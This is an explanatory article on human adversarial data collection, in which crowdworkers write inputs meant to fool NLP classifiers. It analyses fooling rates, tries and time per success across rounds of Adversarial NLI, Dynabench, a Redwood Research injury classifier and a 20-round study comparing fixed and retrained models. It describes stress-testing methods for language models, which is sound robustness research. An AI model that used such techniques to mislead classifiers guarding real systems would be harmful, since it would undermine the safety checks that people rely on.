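# Do retrained models become harder for people to fool? Fooling rates across rounds of human adversarial data collection

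## How a round works and how fooling is measured

Human adversarial data collection builds training and test data for machine-learning models. People write inputs that they expect a particular model to get wrong, other people check the inputs, and engineers train a new model on the result. Each such cycle is called a round, and in the next round the writers attack the new model. Researchers turned to the method around 2019, when language models were matching human scores on standard benchmarks but still failing on simple examples, often because they had learned statistical quirks of the benchmark data. Researchers hope that each retrained model will be harder to fool than the last, but testing this requires care about what is counted.

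### One example through a round

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the loop that later projects built on. Its task is natural language inference, in which the model reads a passage and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). The writers are crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each receives a passage and a target label, and tries to write a hypothesis that fits the label but that the target model, the one under attack in that round, will label differently.

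One passage explained that melee weapons are used for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction, and the writer submitted the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered entailment, so the attempt had apparently succeeded. The interface shows the writer the probability that the model gives to each label. If the model had been right, the writer would have tried another hypothesis for the same passage and label. Writers could make up to 5 attempts in the first round and 10 in later rounds.

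When a writer appears to have fooled the model, the writer may just have got the label wrong. Two validators therefore read the pair and choose a label, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. For the melee sentence, the first validator chose contradiction, the second neutral and the third contradiction, so the writer's label was upheld. Validators can also overrule the writer if they agree on a different label, and if nobody agrees, the organisers discard the example.

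At the end of the round, the organisers set aside some of the confirmed successes as development and test sets. They add the rest to the training set, along with the attempts that the model got right. They then train a new model on this set and the older data, and writers try to fool the new model.

Other tasks use the same loop. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presents a web platform that hosts several of them. In question answering, the model picks the part of a passage that answers a question, and the software compares its choice with the writer's by counting shared words. In hate speech detection, the model decides whether a statement expresses hate against a protected group. For a fourth task, described in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to reject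 story endings in which a character is injured. Writers succeed when the classifier accepts such an ending, but not when it rejects a harmless one.

### The four measures and how they relate

The fooling rate, p, is the share of submitted examples on which the target model disagrees with the writer's label. Papers usually call it the model error rate, but it also counts examples that the writer mislabeled and the model got right. Suppose writers mislabel 5 of every 100 examples, and the model labels all 5 correctly. If the model is wrong on 25 others, p is 30%. If a better model is wrong on only 10 others, p is 15%, and a third of the apparent successes are writer errors.

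The validated fooling rate, v, is the number of successes that validators confirm, divided by all submitted examples. If p is the apparent fooling rate and validators confirm a share q of the apparent successes, then v = pq. A drop in v can therefore come from stricter checking as well as from a better model. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reports a lower validated rate than an earlier question-answering study and suggests that the two main causes are tighter validation and a more robust model.

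Researchers can calculate v over all questions pooled together or average it over writers. A few very productive writers can dominate a pooled rate, so *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) calculates v for each writer and takes the mean. If one person fools the model on 20 of 50 questions and another on 0 of 5, the pooled rate is 36% and the average over writers is 20%.

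Tries to failure is the number of attempts a writer makes for each example that fools the model. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of still needing an nth attempt is (1 − p)^(n−1), since all the earlier ones must have failed. Adding these chances up over all n gives the expected number of tries:

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

A fooling rate of 30% means 3.3 tries per success, and a rate of 15% means 6.7. Dividing all attempts by all successes gives 1/p, where p is the fooling rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. For confirmed successes, the figure is 1/v, where v is the rate of confirmed successes.

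Time to failure is the average time a writer works for each example that fools the model. If an attempt takes s seconds on average and a fraction p of attempts fool the model, time to failure is s/p. At 60 seconds per attempt, halving p from 30% to 15% doubles the time from 200 seconds to 400.

The number of tries per success is therefore the fooling rate in another form, and the time per success adds only the seconds spent on each attempt. A paper that reports a lower fooling rate, more tries and more time has not found three separate signs of robustness. If the time in the example had risen to 600 seconds, writers would have been spending 90 seconds per attempt, perhaps because the easy ideas had run out or because they were new to the job. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), a project on questions about images, reports error rates before and after validation, along with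 about 5 tries and about 4 minutes per success, or about 48 seconds per try.

Bartolo and colleagues use time per validated success as a single metric that combines speed with effectiveness. In their adversarial baseline, writers took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, the validated rate was 1.86%, and each validated success took 4,863 seconds, or about 81 minutes. Dividing 61.5 by 0.0186 gives only about 3,300 seconds. The gap is probably because 61.5 is a median. The calculation needs the average, which a few very slow questions can raise without changing the median.

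Some interfaces make the fooling rate useless. Writers attacking the Redwood classifier watched its score as they edited and could submit only once it fell below 0.05, so every submission was an apparent success. *Beat the AI* (2020), a question-answering project, likewise accepted only questions that the model failed. When failed attempts aren't recorded, the time it takes to produce a successful example is a better measure. Even when every attempt is recorded, Kiela and colleagues warn that rates from different tasks may not be comparable, because the interfaces and target models differ.

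### What a limit on tries does

Most writers do not get to keep trying forever. With a limit of k attempts per session, a share (1 − p)^k of sessions ends without a success, and the sum above stops after k terms. The mean number of attempts per session is then

(1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

The table applies this to two fooling rates and two limits. Its last column counts only the sessions that ended in a success.

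| Fooling rate p | Limit k | Mean attempts, all sessions | Sessions without success | Mean attempts, successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.8 | 17% | 2.3 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 3.2 | 3% | 3.0 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 3.7 | 44% | 2.7 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 5.4 | 20% | 4.2 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 10 lifts the mean from 2.8 to 3.2 with no change in the model. Keeping the limit at 5 hides most of a real improvement. The second model is half as easy to fool, yet the mean rises by only a third, and in successful sessions it hardly changes. Total attempts divided by total successes is the safer count because it stays at 3.3 for the first model and 6.7 for the second under either limit. It is not always clear which count a paper uses. Nie and colleagues describe theirs in the text as attempts per passage until an error or the limit, but the column in their table is labeled "per verified ex."

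The limit can also change the fooling rate when passages differ in difficulty. Suppose writers get equal numbers of easy and hard passages, and fool the model on half of their attempts with easy ones and a tenth of their attempts with hard ones. With a limit of 5 attempts per passage, the overall fooling rate is 23%. With a limit of 10, the same model's rate is 19%, because writers spend more of their attempts on hard passages. Real attempts are also not independent. A writer who sees the model's confidence fall will push further in the same direction, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

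### Fresh attacks and saved test sets

Running the next model on the successful attacks saved from one round is cheaper than collecting fresh attacks, but it doesn't measure how often people can fool the new model. The organisers chose the saved examples because the old model failed on them. In Adversarial NLI, the first-round target model scores zero on its own test set by design, and later models can only match or beat that score. With three equally common labels, random guessing would score 33%. Some of the old model's errors will also have been accidents of one training run, and a second run on the same data would have avoided a few of them, so part of any gain on the saved set would appear without any new examples.

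How strongly the set is biased against one model also depends on the base model, the pretrained network (here usually BERT or RoBERTa) from which engineers train a target model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on ordinary inference data and tested them on the Adversarial NLI sets. On the two rounds that writers had collected against RoBERTa, most models performed at chance, while the large RoBERTa model scored markedly below it. Changing the base model can therefore raise the score on a saved set even if the new model has learned nothing from the writers. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary model to measure how hard such a set is. They add that their evidence on human-written sets is limited because only two of the base models they tested had served as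 adversaries.

Saved test sets can also miss differences that live attackers find. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports a trial in which two models scored within a point of each other on all three saved adversarial test sets, but people writing questions live fooled one about 40% more often than the other. The questions in a saved set are fixed, while a live writer can drop a trick that has stopped working and look for a new one.

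Saved sets are still useful because they test every model on the same items. They can also reveal that a retrained model has started making old mistakes again while writers focus on its newest weakness, which is why Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on the data from all earlier rounds. But only a new attack can measure whether people now find the model harder to fool.

### What has to stay the same between rounds

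Even a fresh attack measures the model together with everything else about the round. Nie and colleagues call a lower error rate a sign of a better model "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". That assumption covers a good deal. To credit a fall in p to retraining on the writers' examples, one needs all of the following to hold steady:

- The base model. A larger or better pretrained network may be harder to fool before it sees a single adversarial example.
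- The source texts. Some passages offer more openings than others, and a new mix of topics or lengths can move p either way.
- The writers. Experienced people know more tricks, while tired or newly recruited ones submit weaker attempts.
- The instructions and the interface, including the limit on tries and any tools. When Bartolo and colleagues put a model in the loop and paid writers a bonus for beating it, the validated rate was 1.86%, against 0.63% in ordinary collection. Software that suggested questions to the writers raised fooling rates more than fivefold in some settings.
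- The pay. A bonus for each success makes it worth going on after a failure, and a larger bonus more so.
- The validation. The number of validators, their training and the rule for ties all decide which successes survive.

Holding all of this constant for months is difficult, so in the more careful studies writers attack several models during the same period. In the trial with the two closely matched models, the organisers assigned writers to models at random, hid which model each writer faced, kept the base pay the same and capped each writer at 50 questions. Ziegler and colleagues gave each writer a randomly chosen classifier each working day, also without saying which. They equalised the time spent on each classifier rather than the number of examples, because some writers may be better at fooling one classifier than another, and equal counts could have biased the comparison.

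Another safeguard is a fixed model, which the organisers leave unchanged from round to round while a second group of writers attacks it. If writers gradually lose interest, p should fall for the fixed model too, so only the extra fall for the updated model is evidence in favour of retraining. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) uses this design. Its organisers ran the conditions in parallel at the same time of day because the quality of crowdworkers' writing can vary with the hour.

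## Adversarial NLI: three rounds of attack on inference models

In Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers attacked three successive inference models. The share of attempts that fooled the model was 29.7% in the first round, 16.6% in the second and 17.5% in the third. Nie and colleagues conclude that the models became more robust over the rounds. There is evidence of some improvement, but the large drop came when the organisers changed several things at once. The step closest to a test of retraining produced a much smaller drop, and only on one kind of text.

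### The three target models

For round 1, the organisers trained BERT-Large on SNLI and MNLI, two large sets of inference examples that crowdworkers had written without trying to fool a model. They took the passages from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, sampling Wikipedia extracts of 250 to 600 characters.

For round 2 the organisers replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a more powerful pretrained network. They trained it on SNLI, MNLI, the round 1 training examples and a version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence. Instead of using a single model, they trained several copies from different random seeds, using the training settings that did best on the round 1 development set. The software picked a copy at random for each attempt, to stop writers from exploiting a flaw in any one copy. The organisers chose new passages from Wikipedia in the same way as before, and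 raised the limit on tries from 5 to 10.

For round 3, the organisers kept the group of RoBERTa models and the limit of 10, added the round 2 examples to the training data, and changed the texts. Only 1,000 of the 6,002 passages came from Wikipedia. The others were news stories, fiction, court and presidential debate transcripts, how-to articles, and longer passages from an older inference dataset.

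Pay went up as the rounds became harder. Writers also earned a bonus for each success that validators confirmed.

### The collection statistics

The table gives the figures that Nie and colleagues report for each round. The Wikipedia row is a subset of round 3.

| Round | Fooling rate | Validated fooling rate | Mean tries | Mean seconds | Median tries | Median seconds | Passages | Training examples | Dev and test examples (each) |
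|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199.2 | 2.0 | 125.2 | 2,080 | 16,946 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355.3 | 4.0 | 189.1 | 2,694 | 45,460 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284.0 | 4.0 | 157.0 | 6,002 | 100,459 | 1,200 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 337.3 | 5.0 | 189.6 | 1,000 | 19,920 | 200 |
| All rounds | 18.54% | 9.52% | 5.7 | 282.9 | 3.0 | 156.3 | 10,776 | 162,865 | 3,200 |

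A few divisions make these columns easier to compare.

| Round | 1 / fooling rate | Reported mean tries | Mean seconds per try | Apparent successes that validators confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 59 | 62% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 56 | 49% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 44 | 49% |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 6.8 | 7.4 | 46 | 47% |

The mean number of tries stays close to one divided by the fooling rate, so it adds almost no evidence of its own.

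Given this match, the organisers probably counted every attempt between one apparent success and the next, including attempts on passages that the writer had to abandon. A count per passage is unlikely because the Wikipedia row has a median of 5 and a mean of 7.4. Under a limit of 10, a median of 5 allows a mean of at most 7.5, and a mean that high would require almost half the sessions to stop at exactly 5 tries and almost all the rest to run to 10. A count per verified example doesn't fit either, because dividing all attempts by the confirmed successes would give 5.5 tries in round 1 and 12.4 in round 2. If the organisers did count from one apparent success to the next, the higher limit in round 2 didn't raise the average simply by letting sessions run longer.

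The validated rate fell by 56% between rounds 1 and 2, while the raw rate fell by 44%. The raw rate fell less because it includes apparent successes that validators did not confirm, which dropped only from 11.4% of all attempts to 8.5%. By round 2 these outnumbered the confirmed successes. Some of them are probably writers' own labelling mistakes, so the validated rate is the better guide. By that measure, the round 2 models were less than half as easy to fool as BERT had been.

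### Round 1 to round 2: everything changed at once

That is a large improvement, but retraining on the writers' examples was only one possible cause. The organisers also used a stronger base model, added the FEVER data and chose at random among several copies of the model. Each of these changes alone could have made the model harder to fool. Doubling the limit could also have lowered the rate, while higher pay and practice probably raised it.

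The round 1 test set gives a rough idea of how much the base model mattered. It contains only examples that BERT got wrong, and RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI without adversarial examples, labeled 47.6% of them correctly. Confirmed successes made up 18.33% of live attempts in round 1. If RoBERTa had faced the same attempts and labeled 47.6% of those successes correctly, the remaining successes would have made up 9.6% of attempts, not far above the 8.07% in round 2.

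This estimate understates how often writers would fool plain RoBERTa in a live attack. It leaves out the attempts that BERT got right but RoBERTa would have got wrong, and it does not account for writers adapting to the new model. Even so, the change of base model could explain much of the drop.

The writers' examples also seem to have helped. Adding FEVER raised RoBERTa's score on the round 1 test set from 47.6% to 54.0%, and adding the round 1 training examples raised it to 68.7%. Those examples cut errors by about a third, so a writer who reused round 1 tricks in round 2 would probably have fooled the model less often.

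The drop in the fooling rate from 18.33% to 8.07% combines the effects of a new base model, more ordinary data, adversarial data and altered working conditions, and the collection statistics can't separate them. To isolate the effect of the round 1 examples, the organisers would have needed a second group of writers in round 2 to attack RoBERTa models trained on everything except those examples, and they had no such group.

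### Round 2 to round 3: a smaller step

The second step is a cleaner test of retraining because the base model, the use of several copies and the limit on tries all stayed the same. The main change to the models was adding the round 2 examples to their training data. If retraining alone had a large effect, it should show up here.

The overall fooling rate rose slightly, from 16.59% in round 2 to 17.47% in round 3, and the validated rate rose from 8.07% to 8.60%. The increase came from the new passages from outside Wikipedia, which had a fooling rate of about 18.1% and a validated rate of about 9.0%, weighted by number of examples. Either the models were weaker on these texts, or the texts gave writers more ways to fool them. RoBERTa's adversarial training had so far used only Wikipedia passages, and it did not bring the fooling rate on other texts below the round 2 level.

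On Wikipedia passages, which allow the closest comparison between the two rounds, the fooling rate fell from 16.59% to 14.79% and the validated rate from 8.07% to 6.92%. Nie and colleagues write that the error rate decreased "substantially", which seems generous because these are relative reductions of 11% and 14%, compared with 44% and 56% in the previous step.

The fall is probably not due to chance in individual attempts. The Wikipedia subset alone contains about 20,000 examples, and if attempts were independent, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points. But attempts aren't independent, because they fall on 1,000 passages, about 20 to each, and a few skilled or careless writers can supply a large share of them. Nie and colleagues give no margin of error that allows for this. They also explain how they selected Wikipedia passages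 for the first two rounds but not for the third, so the passages may differ in difficulty.

The true effect of retraining may have been larger than 1.8 points, because the writers may also have become better at fooling the model. Their pay rose again, and any who had worked in earlier rounds had more practice. The live figures directly support a gain of only about one or two points per round on familiar text.

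### Writers got faster

The average number of tries and the average time per verified error were both higher in rounds 2 and 3 than in round 1. Nie and colleagues say that they "both go up with later rounds", but neither rose overall between rounds 2 and 3. The mean number of tries stayed at 6.4, and the mean time fell from 355 seconds to 284. On Wikipedia passages, the mean number of tries rose to 7.4, but the mean time still fell slightly, to 337 seconds, and the median time barely changed.

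The reason is that writers spent less time on each attempt, about 59 seconds in round 1, 56 in round 2 and 44 in round 3. The new texts can't fully explain the drop, because round 3 attempts on Wikipedia passages still took only 46 seconds. Practice seems the most likely cause, though higher pay may also have attracted or kept faster workers. At their round 2 pace, writers would have needed about 411 seconds for each success on a Wikipedia passage.

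On Wikipedia text, the round 3 models were somewhat harder to fool than the round 2 models when measured by number of tries, but slightly easier when measured by working time. The number of tries is the better measure of how often a model errs under attack. Working time measures how much labour it takes to find a failure, which did not increase from round 2 to round 3.

### Does one round's data help on the next?

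Nie and colleagues also trained models on the data from successive rounds and tested them on all three saved test sets. Differences in pay, speed and the number of tries allowed don't affect this comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent; random guessing would score 33%.

| Base model | Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
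| BERT | + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT | + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT | + rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | + FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa | + FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa | + FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa | + FEVER, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

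Training on a round's data makes a model much more accurate on that round's test set. Adding the round 2 data raises BERT's accuracy on the round 2 test set from 32.6% to 45.2%, and adding the round 3 data raises its accuracy on the round 3 test set from 33.4% to 46.1%.

Training on data from one round did little to help BERT on the tests from later rounds, where it still scored at about the level of guessing. Adding the round 1 data moved BERT from 28.9% to 32.6% on the round 2 test and from 28.8% to 29.3% on the round 3 test. With 1,000 items, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the first gain is borderline and the second is negligible. Adding the round 2 data helped slightly more on the round 3 test, raising BERT from 29.3% to 33.4%.

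Because of how the organisers built the test sets, these results don't establish that the models learned almost nothing about future attacks from the writers' examples. The round 2 set contains only examples that fooled RoBERTa models already trained on the round 1 data. If those models had learned from the round 1 data to resist some kind of attack, writers' attempts of that kind would have failed and never reached the test set.

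Suppose writers make 100 attempts in round 2. A model trained without the round 1 data would get 25 of them wrong. Adding that data corrects 10 of the errors and introduces no new ones, so the target model's fooling rate is 15% instead of 25%. But the organisers can draw the test set only from the 15 remaining failures, and both models score zero on them. The test set shows no benefit from the round 1 data because it leaves out every example on which that data helped.

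The selection effect should be weaker for BERT, which was not the target in round 2. It probably still exists, because two networks trained on the same examples are likely to correct some of the same mistakes. The 3.7-point gain therefore probably underestimates how much the round 1 data helped against the round 2 writers. For RoBERTa, the effect is strong enough to turn the gain into a loss. Adding the round 1 data lowered its score on the round 2 test from 24.2% to 19.3%, because the writers had fooled the RoBERTa models trained with that data.

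The same selection exaggerates the benefit of training on a round's data when it is measured on that round's test set. Adding the round 2 data to RoBERTa's training set cut its error rate on the round 2 test from 80.7% to 55.7%, a relative reduction of 31%. Live writers' apparent success rate on Wikipedia passages was only 11% lower in round 3 than in round 2. The two reductions differ partly because some of the old model's failures were accidental and partly because the live writers could look for new weaknesses.

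Some of the gain on the saved sets may also have little to do with inference. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on all the data but gave it only the hypotheses, without the passages needed to judge them. It scored 46.3% on the round 2 test and 42.8% on the round 3 test, while the full model scored 48.9% and 44.4%. Access to the passage therefore added less than 3 points on these two sets, compared with 24 on the round 1 test.

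Nie and colleagues considered whether poor training data might be to blame, but rejected this because RoBERTa trained on the adversarial data alone reached about 86% on MNLI. They concluded instead that the test sets were very hard. But a model that scores above 40% without the passage must have learned patterns in how people write hypotheses for each label. Those patterns could help it against the next group of writers only if those writers had the same habits.

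To check whether the models had learned the style of particular people, the organisers reserved some writers for the test sets and never trained on their examples. Before any adversarial training, RoBERTa scored about the same on these writers' examples as on the test sets as a whole (31.4% and 31.1%). After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% on the reserved writers and 53.7% overall. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it suggests that a few points of the gain depended on having seen the same writers in training. Most of the gain carried over to new people.

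Training on adversarial examples helped even when the training set stayed the same size. When the organisers replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with the same number of adversarial examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 2 development set rose from 26.1% to 42.9%, and its accuracy on the ordinary datasets hardly changed.

### How few confirmed successes went into training

Successful attacks made up only a small part of the training sets. In round 1, a validated fooling rate of 18.33% on roughly 19,000 examples gives about 3,500 confirmed successes. The organisers put 2,000 of these into the development and test sets, which left about 1,500 for a training set of 16,946. The same calculation for round 2 leaves about 1,800 in a training set of 45,460. Nearly all the other training examples were attempts that the model had got right, along with some on which the validators had overruled the writer.

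When Nie and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of each type, confirmed successes were much more valuable than unverified examples, and models trained on the unverified examples from later rounds performed at chance. The main addition to the round 3 models' training data was therefore fewer than 2,000 confirmed successes, on top of about 943,000 examples from SNLI and MNLI. With so few added, a modest fall in the fooling rate is not surprising, and it doesn't show what effect a larger supply of successful attacks would have had.

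A fourth round might have helped to answer this. Kiela and colleagues describe starting one with passages from a more varied set of Wikipedia featured articles and two different model architectures as targets. They hoped that mixed targets would make the examples less specific to one type of network. But as in round 2, a lower fooling rate could come from the change of architecture rather than from retraining.

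### Recent models on the old test sets

Researchers still use the three test sets, and scores on them have risen a good deal. In 2021 Kiela and colleagues reported that leading models could not score above 50% on the round 2 and round 3 sets, and that GPT-3 was barely above chance with only a few examples in its prompt. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families on the round 3 development set. They used base versions, which lack the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Even the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, did not score above 70%.

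*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports accuracy averaged over the three test sets. Grok 4.7 scored 77.9%, on the first 400 items of each task. Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2%, the older GPT-4o 71.4%, Mistral Large 3 63.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%. The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on all three rounds scored 56.1% in the same comparison. Each model received a single prompt wording, and only Grok reasoned before answering, so these are not the best scores the models could reach.

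Smaller models remain well behind. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models on round 3 using macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels. The models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 without examples in the prompt. The best score with examples was 66.8, from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

The later rounds have also remained harder than the earlier ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report scores for OLMo 3 32B, an open model that no writer had attacked in any round. After they corrected for its preference for certain answers, it scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3. The later sets are therefore harder in general, not only for RoBERTa, the model the writers were trying to fool. Phang and colleagues likewise found that stronger adversaries produced sets harder for models broadly.

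The data have been public for years, so models may have seen the answers during training. The available evidence suggests that this is not the main reason for the higher scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public pretraining data used for an earlier OLMo model. They found text from about 70% of the round 1 and round 2 passages, as expected for Wikipedia, but found only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. Madaan and colleagues trained two models and found no convincing sign that overlap with the training data had raised the models' scores. Neither check covers the private training data of models such as GPT-4o or Grok.

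Grok 4.7's 77.9% doesn't measure how often a person attacking it would succeed, even though the implied error rate of about 22% falls between the fooling rates of rounds 1 and 2. The test sets include only successful attempts, which writers aimed at BERT and RoBERTa in 2019. Even for those models, error rates on the test sets were much higher than live fooling rates. BERT got every item in the round 1 test set wrong, yet writers fooled it on only 29.68% of their attempts. RoBERTa trained on the first two rounds got 79.6% of the round 3 test set wrong, while the live fooling rate in that round was 17.47%.

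## Twenty rounds against a fixed and an updated model

Unlike Adversarial NLI, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, posted in 2021 and revised in 2022) included a control group of writers who kept attacking an unchanged model. Over the same 20 rounds, another group attacked a model that the organisers retrained after every round. The fooling rate stayed roughly constant for the fixed model and fell for the updated one. This appears to be the most direct test so far of whether retraining makes a model harder for people to fool, and the result suggests that it does, at least on the ten passages that the writers worked with.

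### Three groups of writers

The task was again natural language inference, but with two labels instead of three. The organisers chose ten passages and used them in every round. A third group of writers worked without any model.

| Condition | What the writers faced | What the organisers did between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial | No model | Collected more hypotheses |
| Fixed | The starting model | Left the model unchanged |
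| Updated | The latest model | Retrained it with the new hypotheses |

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, an average of 55 per passage. Over 20 rounds, that makes 11,000 per condition and 33,000 in all. The three conditions ran in parallel, and nobody could write for more than one.

*Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022), a talk by one of the organisers, describes the starting model as RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, the ordinary datasets that Nie and colleagues used for their second round. The two projects' fooling rates still aren't comparable, partly because random guesses are right half the time when there are only two labels.

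### How the fooling rates moved

Wallace and colleagues report the fooling rates as curves in a chart and give no values in the text or appendices. The direction of the result is clear, but its size is much less certain than that of the Adversarial NLI result.

The chart's caption describes a validated rate but does not give the denominator, which slightly affects the level of the curves. If writers submit 1,000 hypotheses, validators confirm 100 successes and the organisers discard 100 other examples, the rate is 10% of submissions or 11.1% of the remaining examples. The choice of denominator would affect the trend only if the share of discarded examples changed over the rounds.

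The released data could help determine the numbers more precisely. A third-party copy on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, *dadc-limit-nli*, has a file for each condition with the rounds marked. Running the starting model on the hypotheses people wrote against it should roughly reproduce the fixed model's curve. The updated model's curve would be harder to recover because it would require retraining a model for every round, and a retrained copy doesn't make exactly the same mistakes as the original.

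With 550 hypotheses per round, the curves must also be noisy. At a fooling rate of 20%, each round has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so two neighbouring rounds can easily differ by 3 or 4 points by chance. Averaging over five rounds reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points. To compare the two conditions, one would calculate the change from the first five rounds to the last five in each, then subtract one change from the other. The result has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a relative fall of more than about 3 points would be hard to explain by chance.

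This calculation treats the hypotheses as independent, but they aren't, because some writers are better than others. If each writer supplied 20 hypotheses and the correlation between one person's results were 0.1, the standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large, and the relative fall would have to exceed about 5 points. Twenty rounds give a far better view of a trend than the three in Adversarial NLI, but the small rounds make the curve's exact shape unreliable.

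### What the fixed model rules out

As a simple approximation, write the fooling rate in round t as

v(t) = m(t) × w(t)

where m(t) is how easily a standard writer fools the model, and w(t) covers everything else about the round. If w(t) is the same in both conditions, it cancels when one divides the updated model's rate by the fixed model's rate. The ratio then depends only on the two models.

Suppose both models start with a fooling rate of 20% and the updated one ends at 10%. If the fixed model is still at 20%, retraining has halved the rate. But if the fixed model has dropped to 12%, the updated model's rate is only a sixth lower than the fixed model's, and most of the apparent progress came from something other than retraining. In the actual study, the fixed model's rate was roughly constant, so w(t) was probably steady too, and the fall in the updated model's rate needs little correction.

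Writers fooled the fixed model about as often at the end as at the start. This flat curve is evidence against a general decline in their effort or gradually stricter validation, both of which remain possible explanations for the Adversarial NLI results. It also suggests that writers did not run out of effective attacks, even with 1,100 hypotheses per passage in each condition.

### What it leaves open

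The cancellation works only if the two groups of writers change in the same way. Different people took part in different rounds, and the two adversarial groups never overlapped, so a difference between the writers could look like a difference between the models.

This could happen, for example, if writers leave. As the updated model gets harder to fool, its writers succeed less often, and the most skilled may leave for other work. The model's fooling rate would then keep falling for a while even if the model had stopped improving. Writers facing the fixed model have no such reason to leave, so its flat curve can't rule this out. There is no particular sign that it happened.

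Using separate groups prevents writers from carrying a trick from one model to the other, which could blur the comparison. Ziegler and colleagues accepted that risk by rotating writers among classifiers, which let them compare the same people's performance against each one. Neither design is clearly better, and a result would be more convincing if both produced it.

Returning writers could also reuse a trick that had worked on the fixed model and expect it to work again the next week, while the organisers may have trained the updated model to resist it. This doesn't undermine the result, because retraining is partly meant to stop old tricks from working.

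A more serious gap is that the fixed model received no new data. The updated model trained on successful attacks, but it also trained on thousands of additional hypotheses about the same ten passages. Training on ordinary hypotheses might have produced part of the fall in its fooling rate. To test this, the organisers would have needed a fourth group of writers to attack a model retrained each round on the non-adversarial data. The non-adversarial condition supplied that data, but its writers had no model to attack, so it produced no fooling rate.

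The study therefore gives good evidence that updating a model with its attackers' examples made it harder to fool, but much weaker evidence that the examples had to come from attackers.

### Accuracy on an expert-written test

The second outcome does compare adversarial with ordinary data. The organisers trained models on the hypotheses from each condition and tested them on about 1,000 examples that experts had written to cover a wide range of inference problems. Models trained on data from the updated condition made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the non-adversarial data. If a model trained on the non-adversarial data had made 200 errors on 1,000 examples, one trained on the updated condition's data would have made 148, a gap of about three standard errors, treating the two scores as independent. With 100 errors and 74, the gap would be about two standard errors.

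The advantage appeared only after the first four rounds, or about 2,200 hypotheses. Until then, the non-adversarial data produced better models. Wallace and colleagues argue that many rounds are needed because each exposes only some of the phenomena that matter for the task, while many together can cover most of them. That would explain why earlier projects of one to three rounds had often fixed particular errors without improving performance beyond adversarial test sets. Adversarial NLI stopped after three rounds, but its rounds were far larger, so four rounds is not a general threshold.

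These test results and the fall in the fooling rate could each have happened without the other, partly because they have different baselines. The fooling rates compare an updated model with one that received no new data, while the test scores compare two models that received equal amounts of new data from different sources.

They also use different examples. Suppose half of the successful attacks rely on negation, but only 5% of the test items do. Training the model to handle negation could halve the fooling rate if writers were slow to find new attacks, but it would change the answers to at most 5% of the test items. Now suppose instead that writers notice at once that negation has stopped working and switch to arithmetic. The model has improved and may score higher on the test, but they still fool it as often as before.

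Both measures improved here, which makes it less likely that the updated model had only learned to block a few favourite tricks. The hypotheses also suggest this. Wallace and colleagues found that those from the updated condition were more varied in vocabulary and grammar than the non-adversarial ones and contained fewer annotation artifacts, which are accidental clues to the label. Such clues probably helped RoBERTa on the Adversarial NLI test sets when it could not see the passages, and a model trained on data with fewer of them has less opportunity to rely on them.

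### Ten passages, over and over

The biggest limit on the result is the small number of passages. Adversarial NLI collected about 16 hypotheses per passage in total and used new passages in each round. Wallace and colleagues collected about 1,100 per passage in each condition. By round 20, the updated model could have trained on more than 1,000 hypotheses about every passage used in that round.

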